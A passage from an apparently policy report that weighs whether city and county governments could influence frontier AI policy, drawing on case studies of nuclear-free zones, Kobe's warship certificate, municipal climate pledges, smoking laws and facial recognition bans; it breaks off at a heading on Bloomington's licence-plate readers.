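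The evidence for local influence is unusually good here, because the minister who made the decision gave the councils' conduct as the reason. Other factors also contributed. Some councils objected to the cost or resented instructions from London, and officials admitted privately that some Conservative counties had also done no more than the legal minimum. *Civil Defence in the 1980s*, by Subterranea Britannica, a society that studies underground structures, suggests that the government was itself unready and probably welcomed the excuse. These factors help explain why councils refused and why ministers gave in so easily, but the refusals still contributed to the decision.

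The national Labour Party organised much of the local action that was meant to influence national politics. In June 1981 its national executive advised councils to declare nuclear-free zones and to do only "the bare legal minimum" on nuclear war planning. Margaret Thatcher, then prime minister, pointed out that all 20 councils that refused were Labour.

The government responded with regulations in 1983 that legally required councils to keep their plans up to date, train staff, maintain control centres and take part in exercises, but gave ministers no new means of enforcing these duties. A minister could already appoint someone to do a council's civil-defence work and send it the bill, as the government had done to Coventry and to St Pancras, a London borough, in the 1950s. Officials doubted that this would work on dozens of councils at once. A questionnaire in 1984 still showed wide differences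 in what councils had done, so in 1986 the Home Office set a timetable and threatened to withhold councils' grants.

The councils changed civil defence in some ways. The 1983 regulations required evacuation plans for the first time, and by 1986 the Home Office was presenting civil defence as preparation for any disaster, which councils found easier to accept. But they did not change nuclear weapons policy. American cruise missiles arrived at Greenham Common in November 1983, and Britain still has its own warheads.

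Some critics wanted to punish the councils. In 1987 David Regan proposed taking civil defence away from local government where necessary and protecting defence contractors from council boycotts, according to Statewatch's *The New City Republics* (1991). The following year Parliament passed the law that bars English councils from rejecting suppliers for certain reasons, including work for the armed forces. Nuclear-free zones were only one cause of that law, but it fits the sceptics' warning that a higher government may respond by taking powers away from all councils.

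### Kobe's certificate

Japanese cities manage their own commercial ports under a 1950 law, so a foreign warship needs the city's permission to dock in Kobe. On March 18, 1975, Kobe's assembly voted unanimously to require any visiting warship to first certify that it carried no nuclear weapons, a rule that became known as the Kobe formula. The Japan Times (2014) reports that the French, Indian and Italian navies agreed to it, but the US Navy refused because a certificate would break its policy of neither confirming nor denying that its ships carry nuclear weapons.

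The city only asked for a document, so it did not have to search ships or know anything about weapons. Captains who could not supply the document stayed away. Japan Press Weekly, a left-wing newsletter that supports the formula, says 432 American warships entered the port between 1960 and 1974. None did for the next 50 years. The end of the Vietnam War would have reduced visits anyway, but hardly to zero.

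The policy had drawbacks, including for residents of Kobe. After the earthquake of January 1995, the United States offered to send naval ships with humanitarian aid. The Japan Times reports that the offers were mostly declined, partly because of the resolution. American diplomats also disliked the policy, and in 2000 the consul general for the region began pressing to reopen the port, according to The Japan Times' *Kobe declaration a thorn in the side of diplomacy* (2001).

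Kobe's effect on national policy is much harder to find. The Japanese government had announced in 1967 that it would not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, so the city was enforcing a principle that the government already professed but enforced less strictly. American warships continued to use bases at Yokosuka and Sasebo, and in 2010 a government panel concluded that Japan had tacitly allowed nuclear-armed ships to call at its ports. When the governor of Kochi Prefecture proposed a similar rule in 1999, the foreign ministry objected and the prefectural assembly did not adopt it. Most Japanese local governments have declared themselves nuclear-free, but very few have tried to do what Kobe did.

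On March 24, 2025, the minesweeper USS Warrior docked in Kobe without the certificate required under the Kobe Formula. Japan Press Weekly's *USS ‘Warrior’ arrives at Kobe wharf in disregard of ‘Kobe Formula’* (2025) said the visit disregarded the policy, while the U.S. Navy's *USS Warrior Visits Kobe* (2025) called it a scheduled port visit. A minesweeper was a shrewd choice because nobody would expect one to carry nuclear weapons, and the navy had removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships in the early 1990s. The formula may still deter larger ships, but it had always depended partly on American reluctance to test it.

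### American zones and their contracting clauses

American nuclear-free zones began with opposition to nuclear power. In 1978, voters in Missoula County, Montana, used a zoning measure to ban nuclear facilities other than medical ones. A campaigners' registry cited by Schregel listed 84 nuclear-free cities and towns in 1984 and 132 by November 1986, including New York and Chicago, which together had about ten million residents.

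Many of these declarations had no more force than Manchester's. Others included rules on what the city could buy:

- Takoma Park, Maryland, a suburb of Washington, adopted its ordinance in 1983. The city may not sign contracts with companies that work on nuclear weapons unless the council grants a waiver, and a citizens' committee watches the contracts. In 2012 the council granted a waiver so that the library could use Hewlett-Packard computers.
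- Berkeley, California, adopted a similar rule by popular vote in 1986. In 2009 its library needed a waiver too, because 3M, which serviced the book-checkout machines, would not sign the city's nuclear-free form.
- Oakland, next to Berkeley, went furthest. The measure its voters approved in 1988 restricted weapons work and the transport of nuclear materials in the city, as well as the city's own contracts and investments.

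The waivers show a difficulty with such clauses. Companies that make weapons parts also make computers and library machines, and a small city may have few other suppliers. If it grants a waiver whenever the alternative is inconvenient, companies have no reason to change. Neither Hewlett-Packard nor 3M gave up defence work to keep a library's custom. The clauses may still have kept the issue in front of councillors, who had to discuss nuclear weapons whenever they wanted a waiver. (City laws against companies that did business in apartheid South Africa used the same device, with more customers behind them.)

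Oakland's law threatened federal interests because the city had a large port, naval and army supply depots, and roads and railways that carried military cargo. The federal government sued, and in *United States v. City of Oakland* (1990) a federal judge struck the ordinance down, ruling that it interfered with federal powers over war and defence and conflicted with federal laws on atomic energy and hazardous cargo. The ordinance's breadth was a large part of the problem. Oakland later adopted a narrower ordinance on the city's own contracts and investments, where a city has better legal protection because it is acting as a customer.

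Hawaii County weakened its restrictions on nuclear weapons without a court case. According to Schregel's notes, it adopted them by ordinance in 1981, then exempted the military in 1984 in a dispute over a warship's visit to a local festival. In 1986, 65% of voters rejected an attempt to restore the original rule. Voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had rejected a ban on nuclear weapons research in 1983. Local voters were not reliably more anti-nuclear than the federal government when a measure would mean losing visitors or jobs.

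Requests to Congress went a little better. In 1982 hundreds of New England town meetings voted for a "freeze", meaning that the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The freeze was a national campaign that used local votes to show public support, much as PauseAI might. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate did not, and later that month the House voted to release money for the new MX missile. Members could support both because the resolution committed them to very little. In 1987 the superpowers agreed to scrap a whole class of missiles, but the arrival of a new Soviet leader explains the timing better than the town meetings do.

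### Mayors for Peace and the Cities Appeal

Local campaigning on nuclear weapons has since become much more organised. Mayors for Peace, which the mayor of Hiroshima started in 1982, has more than 8,000 member cities in over 160 countries. It campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons by 2020, but more than 13,000 warheads still existed at the start of that year.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons launched its Cities Appeal in 2018 with a narrower request, that cities ask their national governments to sign the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Paris, Berlin, Manchester, Washington and Los Angeles have joined. No nuclear-armed state or NATO member has signed the treaty, nor have Japan, South Korea or Australia, which also rely on American nuclear protection. New Zealand ratified it in 2018, but by then it had done without that protection for more than thirty years.

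National policy came closest to changing in Norway and Germany, which attended the treaty's first meeting as observers in 2022. Oslo and Berlin had both joined the appeal, but both countries had also elected new governments in 2021 that included parties already in favour of attending. Neither government signed the treaty, and both stayed away from the 2025 meeting. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear protection look more valuable, and that outweighed the pressure from several thousand member cities.

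### What the councils could withhold

The clearest effects came where a local government controlled something that a national government wanted. The table groups the main cases by what the local government controlled.

| Case | What the local government could withhold | Traceable effect | Effect on national nuclear policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British councils, 1982 | Staff and plans for a national exercise | The home secretary cancelled the exercise, then imposed new duties | None; civil defence changed somewhat |
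| Kobe, from 1975 | A berth in its port | No American warship came for 50 years | None visible |
| Oakland, 1988 | Permission for weapons work and cargo, until a court intervened | A lawsuit that the city lost | None |
| New Zealand zones | Nothing that a warship needed | None directly | Possibly some, through Labour and public opinion |
| Cities Appeal | Nothing | None | None among nuclear-armed states or NATO members |

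Control was not enough by itself. British councils could withhold their staff because the government had no practical way to replace them. Kobe had a legal right to manage its port, but Oakland had no such right over federal cargo.

But the effects that are easiest to trace are not necessarily the most important. If the New Zealand zones moved even a few Labour delegates or a single MP, they may have achieved more than Kobe did. Such influence leaves few documents. The British letter survives because a minister had to explain a decision to a colleague, but officials rarely have reason to record that the public mood has made a policy harder to abandon. These cases therefore give premise 3 of the persuasion view one plausible success and several failures, but no proof.

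### How much of this applies to AI?

Frontier AI resembles nuclear weapons in the ways that made councils want to act. The people in danger have no direct say over the technology, a boundary sign protects nobody, and national governments regard it as their responsibility. Bloomington's councillors predictably faced the same jokes that Lord Elton made.

However, councils have less to withhold when it comes to frontier AI. Britain's government depended on county staff for civil defence, but no American law yet gives councils a duty on frontier AI that they could refuse to perform. AI developers do need land, power and water for data centres from some localities, so a county with a proposed site is closer to Kobe's position than a city council that passes a resolution is.

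Kobe's use of certificates is worth copying. An inspector in Bloomington could not tell whether a system was superintelligent, but a city can ask a supplier to certify something the supplier knows, such as whether an outside auditor has tested the model. A false certificate would then be a matter of contract or fraud. The method works only where the city can refuse the supplier something, as Kobe can refuse a berth, so it could cover models the city contracts for but not those that residents reach over the internet. A supplier may also choose to lose the city's business, as the navy gave up one port for half a century rather than change a rule it applied worldwide.

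AI campaigners will also have less time if superintelligence arrives as quickly as Rollo fears. New Zealand refused the Buchanan almost four years after Devonport's declaration, and New Zealanders had been arguing about French tests for much longer. A change in public opinion that slow could come too late for AI. Superintelligence is also still hypothetical, whereas nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, so campaigners did not have to persuade anyone that they worked. However, AI campaigners can cite warnings from AI companies themselves, while the peace movement had no such warnings from the US Navy.

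New Zealand had no nuclear weapons to give up, and its ban did not reduce anyone else's arsenal. American councils that ask the federal government to restrain frontier AI are more like the New England towns in 1982, because the companies, the jobs and the military interest are in their own country. Councils in a country without a frontier developer might find their government easier to persuade, but that government could do much less about the risk.

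## Do cities keep voluntary pledges, and do the pledges matter? Climate

Climate pledges are easier to check than nuclear-free declarations, which usually came from councils that had no missiles to remove. A city can estimate how much greenhouse gas its residents and businesses emit, pledge to reach a lower figure by a certain year, and later check whether it did. Thousands of cities have made such pledges. These cities tend to do more about climate change than others, but this seems to be mostly because they already wanted to.

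### Two pledges and who checks them

The Kyoto Protocol, a treaty that limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions, took effect on February 16, 2005 without the United States. That day Greg Nickels, the mayor of Seattle, began asking other mayors to meet the American target themselves by cutting emissions to 7% below the 1990 level by 2012. The City of Lawrence's *Endorsing the U.S. Mayors’ Climate Protection Agreement* (2006) contains the text of the resulting agreement. In it, the mayors urge the federal and state governments to meet the target and ask Congress for a system of tradable emission allowances. The mayors themselves promise to "strive to meet or exceed" the target locally, and the agreement lists 12 suggested measures, such as more efficient city vehicles and better building codes. Mayors joined by signing a short form and sending it to Seattle.

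The U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors Climate Protection Center* lists 1,066 signatories, including Bloomington, Indiana. But a year before the deadline, Breggin's *Will Mayors Hit Climate Targets?* (2011) found no uniform or central system for measuring progress. Seattle had documented that it met the target, but most signatories were not reporting progress in numbers.

The mayors' requests to Washington had mixed results. In 2009 the House of Representatives passed a bill to create tradable emissions allowances, but the Senate never voted on it. Breggin noted in 2011 that the mayors had so far failed to persuade Congress. Cities did receive $2.8 billion from the Obama administration for local energy efficiency, through a grant programme that the U.S. Conference of Mayors takes credit for conceiving. Congress evidently found it easier to fund cities' energy projects than to limit emissions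 nationwide. In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would stop regulating greenhouse gases.

The Global Covenant of Mayors, a worldwide network, asks more of its members. *The Urban Advantage* (2025), the network's report, counts 13,830 member cities and local governments in 148 countries, about four-fifths of them in the European Union and Western Europe. Members earn badges for measuring their emissions, setting a target and writing a plan. About 67% have a badge for work on cutting emissions, but the network gives no badge for lower emissions. It projects from members' targets that they could cut 4.5 billion tonnes a year by 2050.

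European members face closer checks. Since 2015, signatories of the EU Covenant of Mayors have pledged to cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 40% by 2030, according to Eurocities' *Covenant of Mayors*. They are supposed to report their progress every two years.

### Willing cities sign

Suppose that 20 out of 100 cities have residents who care a lot about the climate. Those 20 would cut their emissions by 15% with or without a pledge, and the other 80 would cut theirs by 5%. If only the 20 sign a pledge, signatories will cut their emissions by three times as much as the other cities, even if the pledge has no effect. This is selection bias, which arises here because the cities that choose to sign differ from the others in ways that also affect their emissions.

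Selection bias also limits what a count of signatories can show. A long list is some evidence of public support, since it means many councils were willing to sign. But members of Congress could learn more from the signature of Carmel, Indiana, which had a Republican mayor, than from that of Berkeley, California, whose concern about the climate was already well known.

The most detailed test of whether plans themselves change anything comes from California. Millard-Ball (2012), in *Do City Climate Plans Reduce Emissions?*, studied 478 cities and eight outcomes that climate plans usually try to change. They included green buildings, home solar panels, waste programmes, petrol sales and the share of residents who drive to work alone. Cities with plans did better on all eight. Millard-Ball then tried to remove the effect of selection in four ways, using all four where the data allowed:

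1. Control for known differences between cities, such as population, education and how residents voted on environmental measures.
2. Match each city that began climate planning with five that had seemed about equally likely to begin but had not.
3. Compare each city with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference between cities, even one that nobody measured.
4. Combine the second and third methods.

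Millard-Ball found no reliable effect on any of the eight outcomes. For example, cities with climate plans had 13 more home solar installations than matched cities without them, a large difference given that the median city had only 20. But this difference disappeared when Millard-Ball compared cities with themselves over time. The cities with plans may already have had more solar installers or higher electricity bills.

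Cities with plans were also more likely to require green building methods, but the timing is only weak evidence that the plans led to the requirements. Of 15 cities with both, eight adopted the plan first, five adopted the requirement first, and two adopted both in the same year.

Residents' environmental preferences explained much more about which cities wrote plans and what they did. In interviews, staff in progressive cities said they rarely needed to cite the plan, because their colleagues and elected officials wanted green measures anyway.

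The study measured policies and behaviour, not emissions, and some effects on transport could take ten years or more to appear. It also cannot rule out small effects. But Millard-Ball found that a city was more likely to start climate planning if its neighbours had done so. That supports the persuasion view's premise that councils copy each other, although the planning they copied seems to have made little difference.

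State policy is another source of selection. The Center for Global Sustainability's *Mapping the Landscape of City Climate and Energy Policies in the United States* (2026) found that cities were most active in its first tier of states, and said differences in state policy might be the reason. In those states, it is hard to separate the effects of city action from those of state policy.

### How many cities are on track?

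Most cities that publish figures have cut their emissions, but fewer have cut them as fast as they promised. *Pledges and Progress* (Markolf, Azevedo and colleagues, 2020), a study for the Brookings Institution, covers the 100 largest American cities. Only 45 had both an emissions target and a starting measurement, and only 32 of those had measured again since 2010. Emissions had fallen in 26 of the 32 and risen in six. Los Angeles had cut its emissions by about 47% since 1990, while those of Tucson, Arizona, had grown by 39%. About two-thirds of the 32 were behind schedule, so only about 11 of the 100 largest cities could show that they were on track.

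Some of the reductions have causes other than city policy, since a city's emissions also fall when its regional power company replaces coal with gas. Markolf and colleagues estimated that if all 45 cities met their targets, they would cut emissions by about 365 million tonnes a year, around 6% of American emissions in 2017. They compared this with the 300 to 450 million tonnes that the switch from coal to gas saved in 2018.

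Results from Europe look better. In Carbon Brief's *Are European cities delivering on their climate commitments?* (2020), Hsu and colleagues summarised their study of 1,066 members of the EU Covenant. The cities had promised to cut emissions by 24% on average and had achieved about 15%. Nearly 60% were on track to meet their 2020 targets. About 40% were cutting emissions faster than their countries, which suggests that some did more than follow the national trend.

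But the covenant had more than 10,000 members, and Hsu and colleagues could assess only those with enough data. The true share on track could be anywhere from about 6%, if none of the other members were on track, to about 96%, if all of them were. Neither extreme is likely, but cities that are doing badly have less reason to report their figures. The cities on track had also set slightly easier targets, which may partly explain their success.

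Even good inventories have errors. Gurney, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of greenhouse gas emissions in U.S. cities*, compared the inventories of 48 cities with independent estimates and found that the cities under-reported their emissions by 18.3% on average. Some left out particular fuels or sources. A city that makes the same omission every year may still get its trend about right. Under-reporting therefore matters more for the total than for the cuts that mayors announce, such as the 48% cut since 1990 reported in the City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Releases Five-Year Update to Climate Action Plan*.

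City plans can also be too optimistic from the start. J-PAL's *Reviewing the Impact and Cost-Effectiveness of Local Climate Action* (2026), which covers 161 studies of the kinds of measures in city plans, found that energy-efficiency programmes often saved less than engineers had predicted. Some households used more energy because efficient appliances were cheaper to run, and others took subsidies for things they would have bought anyway.

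### Does joining a network cut emissions?

C40 is a network of nearly 100 large cities, with stricter entry requirements than most such networks. C40 and the Global Covenant of Mayors reported that emissions per person in C40 cities fell by 7.5% between 2015 and 2024, according to Grist. That figure alone doesn't show whether membership helped, because there is no comparison with cities outside the network.

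Lot, Goyal and Hoppe (2025), in *Do Transnational Municipal Networks Accelerate the Net-Zero Transition?*, studied 795 cities in OECD countries, 43 of them C40 members, from 2002 to 2018. They compared how emissions changed in member cities after joining with how they changed in other cities over the same years, and found no statistically significant effect. The results from one of their methods are consistent with anything from a cut of 1.2 million tonnes a year, nearly 4% of an average member's emissions, to an increase of 0.9 million tonnes.

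Using another method, Lot and colleagues found that emissions fell in the year before cities joined. They could not tell whether some cities had made cuts in order to qualify, which would mean C40's entry rules did some good, or whether C40 had admitted cities that were already cutting, which would be selection bias again.

The study used a global map of fossil fuel emissions instead of cities' own figures, which avoids the problem of self-reporting. But the map spreads much of each country's fuel use according to how bright places are at night, so it could easily miss the drop in emissions when a city insulates its homes.

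Interviews in Copenhagen and Bogotá suggested that C40 helped cities set or keep ambitious goals but had little influence on whether they carried them out. Cities can also depend on the national government to reach targets they set themselves. In 2022, Copenhagen gave up its goal of becoming carbon-neutral by 2025 after the company that burns its waste failed to get state money for capturing carbon.

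Rachel Krause and three colleagues compared American cities between 2010 and 2015 in *Do municipal efforts ‘move the needle’ in reducing local greenhouse gas emissions?* (2025). Cities that completed an emissions inventory in that period then emitted about 22 pounds less carbon dioxide per person than they otherwise would have, according to the University of Kansas' *Study finds cities that conducted greenhouse gas emissions inventories moved needle*. The inventory analysis covered 702 municipalities. Hiring sustainability staff had no significant effect. The reduction is less than a thousandth of an average American's yearly emissions, but it suggests that finding out where emissions come from can help a little.

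### Berkeley bans gas pipes

Berkeley also had a voluntary target, an 80% cut in emissions by 2050 that its voters had approved. In July 2019 it went further and became the first American city to ban gas connections in most new buildings, starting in January 2020. Builders would have to install electric heating and stoves instead. The rule was easy to enforce because building inspectors can recognise a gas pipe, which they could not do with a superintelligent system.

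Other councils quickly copied Berkeley, and few local measures have spread so fast. By early 2023 nearly 100 American cities and counties, most of them in California, had adopted rules that required or encouraged all-electric buildings. San Francisco, San José and Seattle restricted gas in new buildings, and New York City passed its own law in December 2021. Not all of these measures were outright bans.

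The backlash was just as fast. Arizona forbade its cities to ban gas in February 2020, seven months after Berkeley's vote, and Louisiana, Oklahoma and Tennessee followed that year. In 2021 another 16 states did the same:

- in the South: Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Georgia, Kentucky, Mississippi, Texas and West Virginia;
- in the Midwest: Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Ohio;
- elsewhere: New Hampshire, Utah and Wyoming.

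Idaho, Montana, North Carolina and North Dakota joined them in 2023. Gas companies lobbied for these laws, and most of the states had no local ban to overturn. A vote in a city about 2,000 miles away led to Bloomington losing a power it had never used. Sceptics warn about this kind of retaliation, and most of the cities it affected had done nothing to provoke it.

The California Restaurant Association sued Berkeley in 2019. A district judge dismissed its main claim, but in April 2023 the federal appeals court for the western states reversed that decision, citing a 1970s federal law that bars states and cities from regulating the energy use of many household and commercial appliances. Berkeley had argued that it was regulating pipes, not appliances. The judges reasoned that a stove with no gas supply cannot use gas, so the ban indirectly controlled the stove's energy use. The full court declined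 to rehear the case in January 2024, and two months later Berkeley agreed to stop enforcing the ordinance and repeal it.

Several other western cities suspended or dropped their own bans. Climate campaigners in Berkeley then gathered signatures for a ballot measure to tax gas use in large buildings. Voters rejected it by about two to one in November 2024, which suggests that even in Berkeley, support for climate policy is limited when voters can see the cost.

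In May 2023, about two weeks after the appeals court's first ruling, New York State's legislature became the first to ban gas and other fossil fuels in most new buildings by statute. The law was to cover buildings of up to seven storeys from 2026 and taller ones from 2029, with exceptions for places such as restaurants and hospitals. The western court's ruling did not bind New York, and a federal judge there upheld the law in July 2025. In November 2025, however, the state agreed to delay the law while the gas industry's appeal went ahead.

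Berkeley's ban provides evidence for both the persuasion view and the sceptical view. Dozens of cities imitated it, and a large state adopted a similar rule after its biggest city did. But about half the states barred their cities from passing such bans, and those state laws have outlasted Berkeley's ban. A council that passes the first binding rule on advanced AI should expect both imitation and state bans on such rules, and will have little control over which states react which way.

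The court's reasoning also matters for AI. Berkeley regulated gas pipes because it could not regulate gas stoves. A city that cannot regulate AI models might similarly try to control the buildings or cables that serve them, and a judge could again look at what the rule was meant to do.

### What could a city count for frontier AI?

Climate pledges work as well as they do because small local cuts in emissions add up, but there are exceptions. California's cap-and-trade system limits total emissions from many sources and lets companies trade permits, so a local cut can leave more permits for others to use. St-Louis and Millard-Ball (2016), in *Cap-and-trade, crowding out, and the implications for municipal climate policy motivations*, consider how this affects cities' reasons for acting.

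Frontier AI risk has no equivalent of the tonne. The table lists some quantities that a council might use instead.

| Quantity | Could a city measure it? | Could a city reduce it? | Connection to frontier AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe | No; experts disagree widely | Not by itself | This is the risk |
| Computing power used to train frontier models in the city | Roughly, if the developer cooperates | Yes, by refusing sites | Weak if the training moves elsewhere |
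| City systems that use a model with no outside safety audit | Yes, from its contracts | Yes, by changing what it buys | Small, unless suppliers change their models |
| Pension money invested in frontier developers | Yes | Yes, by selling | Very weak, since someone else buys the shares |
| Time needed to restore water or emergency calls after a cyberattack | Yes, through drills | Yes, through backups and training | Limits the damage but does not make the attack less likely |

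Computing power seems the closest equivalent to a tonne of emissions, because it is a physical quantity and state laws already use it to define frontier models. But most cities would start at zero, so they could truthfully report keeping their pledge without doing anything. A city with a large data centre could report a real cut, but the developer might train the same model in another state, leaving the risk unchanged.

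Recovery time is the best quantity for a city to base a pledge on when the risk is misuse or some kinds of accident. A city could promise to restore its emergency phone lines within four hours of a simulated attack, ask an outside examiner to run the drill, and publish the result. That pledge would be easier to check than most climate pledges, and residents would benefit even if no other city joined. It would do nothing about an AI system that no one could control, and pledges based on the other quantities would do little.

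The city could also start with an inventory that lists every AI system its departments use, the company that supplies it and the services that would stop if it failed. Krause's result gives a modest reason to think an inventory would be useful, though an emissions inventory is quite different from a list of software.

A council resolution on superintelligence is harder to evaluate because its purpose is to change other people's decisions. If 200 councils pass one, the total will mostly reflect which towns were already worried. A better test would compare towns where a resolution passed by one vote with towns where it failed by one vote, to see whether their state legislators and members of Congress later behaved differently. These towns should be fairly similar, so prior differences in concern would affect the result much less. Bloomington's resolution would not qualify because it passed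 9–0.

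## Do binding local bans last and spread? Smoking, facial recognition and hiring algorithms

After Berkeley banned gas pipes in new buildings, New York State adopted a similar rule and about half the states barred their cities from passing such bans. One case can't show whether states more often copy local bans or block them. Smoking laws are a better test, because hundreds of cities and most states passed them over the same 25 years. Local rules on police surveillance and hiring software are closer to AI, and they also show how people behave once a ban is in force.

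### From city smoking laws to state ones

In 2006 Shipan and Volden tested whether city laws make a state law more likely (the snowball effect) or less likely (the pressure valve effect). They used data from 1975 to 2000 on all 50 states and every city with more than 50,000 people. They studied restrictions on smoking in government buildings, smoking in restaurants, and selling cigarettes outside their original packs, which makes them easier for children to buy. Between 31 and 40 states adopted each of the three restrictions during that period.

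For every year in which a state still lacked a given law, Shipan and Volden calculated what share of its people lived in cities that already had one. They then tested whether a larger share made the state more likely to pass the law that year. They controlled for the state's politics, adult smoking rate and tobacco production, the strength of the lobbies on each side, and what neighbouring states had done.

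Across all states together, local laws had no clear effect. The two effects became visible only when Shipan and Volden took account of how professional each legislature was, on an index that rises with legislators' pay, staff and time in session. In that model, going from no local coverage to complete coverage changed the log-odds of a state law (a way of expressing probability that lets effects be added together) by:

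−4.54 + 14.03 × professionalism

The result is negative for a legislature that scores near zero and turns positive at a score of about 0.32. The pressure valve effect clearly outweighed the snowball effect in just over half the states, and the two roughly cancelled out in about a third. Local laws clearly helped in only the few remaining states.

Using legislators' salaries instead of the index gave much the same result. The table shows the estimated chance that a state would restrict smoking in restaurants in a given year.

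| Legislators' yearly salary, in 2000 dollars | No one covered by local laws | Half the population covered |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4% | Almost 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Under 2% | Over 16% |

Full-time legislators with capable staff have time to find out how a city's law worked, and some reason to adopt it if it is popular. In New York, policymakers were reassured that restaurants had survived in places with local smoking laws. Legislators with little time are more likely to think local laws have already dealt with the problem.

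Lobby groups made a similar difference. Each extra 1% of the population under local laws raised the odds of a state law by just over 2% where health organisations were among the ten most influential lobbies, but lowered the odds by more than 3% where they were not in the top 20. This evidence is weaker, because when Shipan and Volden analysed the three laws separately, the pattern was statistically clear only for cigarette sales. States also influenced one another more consistently than cities influenced states. For a state with four neighbours, each additional neighbour with a law raised the odds of adopting one by 59%.

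If AI follows the pattern of smoking, local bans in Bloomington and elsewhere in Indiana would do more to delay a state law than to bring one about, because Indiana has a part-time legislature. California and New York have two of the most professional legislatures, but both already have frontier AI laws, and California's overrides new local rules on the same subject.

Shipan and Volden thought that where cities have only limited power over a subject, as they do over AI, campaigners might keep pressing the state, but they did not test this. They also could not test whether policies spread from cities to Congress, because there is only one Congress. They expected such spread to depend on active national groups that build on local and state successes.

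### Facial recognition after San Francisco

Facial recognition software compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. Police mostly use it to identify suspects recorded on camera. By 2024 it had contributed to the wrongful arrest of at least seven Americans, six of them Black, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*.

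In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition, under an ordinance by Aaron Peskin, then a city supervisor. The ordinance also required public disclosure and debate before police could obtain other new surveillance tools. Several cities adopted the disclosure and debate requirements without a ban. New America's *With Congress Passing on Police Surveillance Bills* counts New York City as the fourteenth with such an oversight law, after Seattle, Nashville and others. These laws generally require police to disclose which technologies they use, let residents comment before a new one goes into service, and give the council a way to supervise it.

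Facial recognition bans spread quickly at first. Within three years, at least 16 more municipalities had followed San Francisco, according to EFF, a digital-rights group. Most banned only government use, but Portland's ban also covered private organisations, according to Biometric Update's *Portland, Oregon bans face biometrics for businesses and local police*. Biometric Update's *Red or blue, US communities want brakes on government use* reports that the council in West Lafayette, Indiana, voted 5–4 to advance a ban in 2021 and that the mayor promised to veto it.

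After that the number of places with local rules hardly grew. The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021) counted nearly two dozen cities with limits on government use in May 2021. The *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the industry's trade group, the Security Industry Association, counted 23 local jurisdictions with facial recognition laws in December 2025. The two counts may use different definitions, but rapid growth between them is unlikely.

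States continued to restrict facial recognition, usually by setting conditions instead of banning it. Laperruque (2025), in *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, found limits on police use in 15 states by the end of 2024, up from 12 in 2022. Four states required a warrant or another court order, and seven did not let police arrest someone based on a match alone. Oregon passed the first state limit in 2017, two years before San Francisco acted, though Oregon's law applied only to body cameras.

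It is hard to tell whether local bans led to these state laws. The states that require a court order are Maine, Massachusetts, Montana and Utah. EFF's list of local bans includes six municipalities in Massachusetts and one in Maine, which fits the snowball effect. It includes none in Montana or Utah, where legislators evidently did not need a local example. California also fits poorly, because it has well-paid legislators and several cities with bans, yet it let its only limit on police use, a ban on facial recognition with body cameras, expire in January 2023.

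Some large companies also restricted their facial recognition products for a while. In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition software, Amazon suspended police use of its system, and Microsoft said it would not sell its own to American police without a national law. The local bans may have made these decisions easier, but all three companies announced them within weeks of George Floyd's murder by a police officer in Minneapolis. The protests that followed probably influenced the companies, and they also prompted several of the bans. Smaller companies supplied police instead, including Clearview AI, which built its database from pictures on the public internet and kept seeking police customers.

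### How New Orleans and San Francisco loosened their rules

New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020, along with most licence-plate readers and devices that imitate mobile-phone towers. Police had admitted hiding their use of facial recognition from the council for years, according to EPIC (2022), a privacy group. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let officers request facial recognition searches in violent-crime investigations (Police Magazine, 2022). The mayor and several civic groups had supported the change.

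The police did not follow the looser rules. From early 2023 until April 2025, the non-profit Project NOLA scanned public places with more than 200 cameras and sent alerts to officers' phones whenever a face matched its watchlist. At least 34 arrests followed. The ordinance required quarterly reports, but the police reported none of this to the council, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation*. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, objected that many of the open-records and privacy laws that apply to a government agency do not apply to a private network.

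Police had thus hidden their use of the technology before the ban and bypassed the council again after it relaxed the ban. The council considered a new ordinance to expand the permitted uses, but its sponsor, Oliver Thomas, withdrew it in August 2025. His mayoral campaign said the ordinance needed further study, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

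San Francisco voters weakened the city's rules on March 5, 2024, when they approved Proposition E, which covered several police matters, including car chases and paperwork. The measure also lets police test surveillance technology for a year or more unless the Board of Supervisors intervenes, according to KQED's *Police want drones in car chases*. Before the vote, the City Attorney's Office warned that this would create a loophole in the facial recognition ban, according to Mission Local (2024). By July 2026, an opponent's commentary on the local news site 48 Hills, *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026), described the ban as ineffective.

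### Asking another police force to search

A city can ban its police from using a tool, but it usually has no authority over the police in the next town. The Washington Post found that San Francisco officers had asked other agencies to run facial recognition searches at least five times since the ban, according to Biometric Update. Some requests went to a regional intelligence centre and others to the police in neighbouring Daly City. None of the searches succeeded. Police in Austin, Texas, which also had a ban, made 13 requests to the force in Leander, a suburb with no such rule. An officer there ran searches through Leander's Clearview account and emailed back the results, some of which led to arrests.

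Some councils had written this loophole into their bans. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts databases and technology that another government entity operates. Councilmember Ricky Burgess voted for it under protest and told colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition." Boston, Madison and Alameda adopted similar wording, according to The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021).

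Austin's written rule closed this loophole, but the outside searches still happened. The rule barred city employees from using facial recognition software or "information obtained" from it, with certain exceptions. The city said it had been unaware of a complaint about the searches. Reporters found the searches by reading police emails, which suggests that nobody in the city government was routinely checking.

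Eighteen known requests is a small number for two large cities, and the bans may have prevented many more searches. But the total would not include requests that officers made by phone and never wrote down. Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's former district attorney, thought the police were using the technology without saying so.

### Bloomington's ban on licence-plate readers

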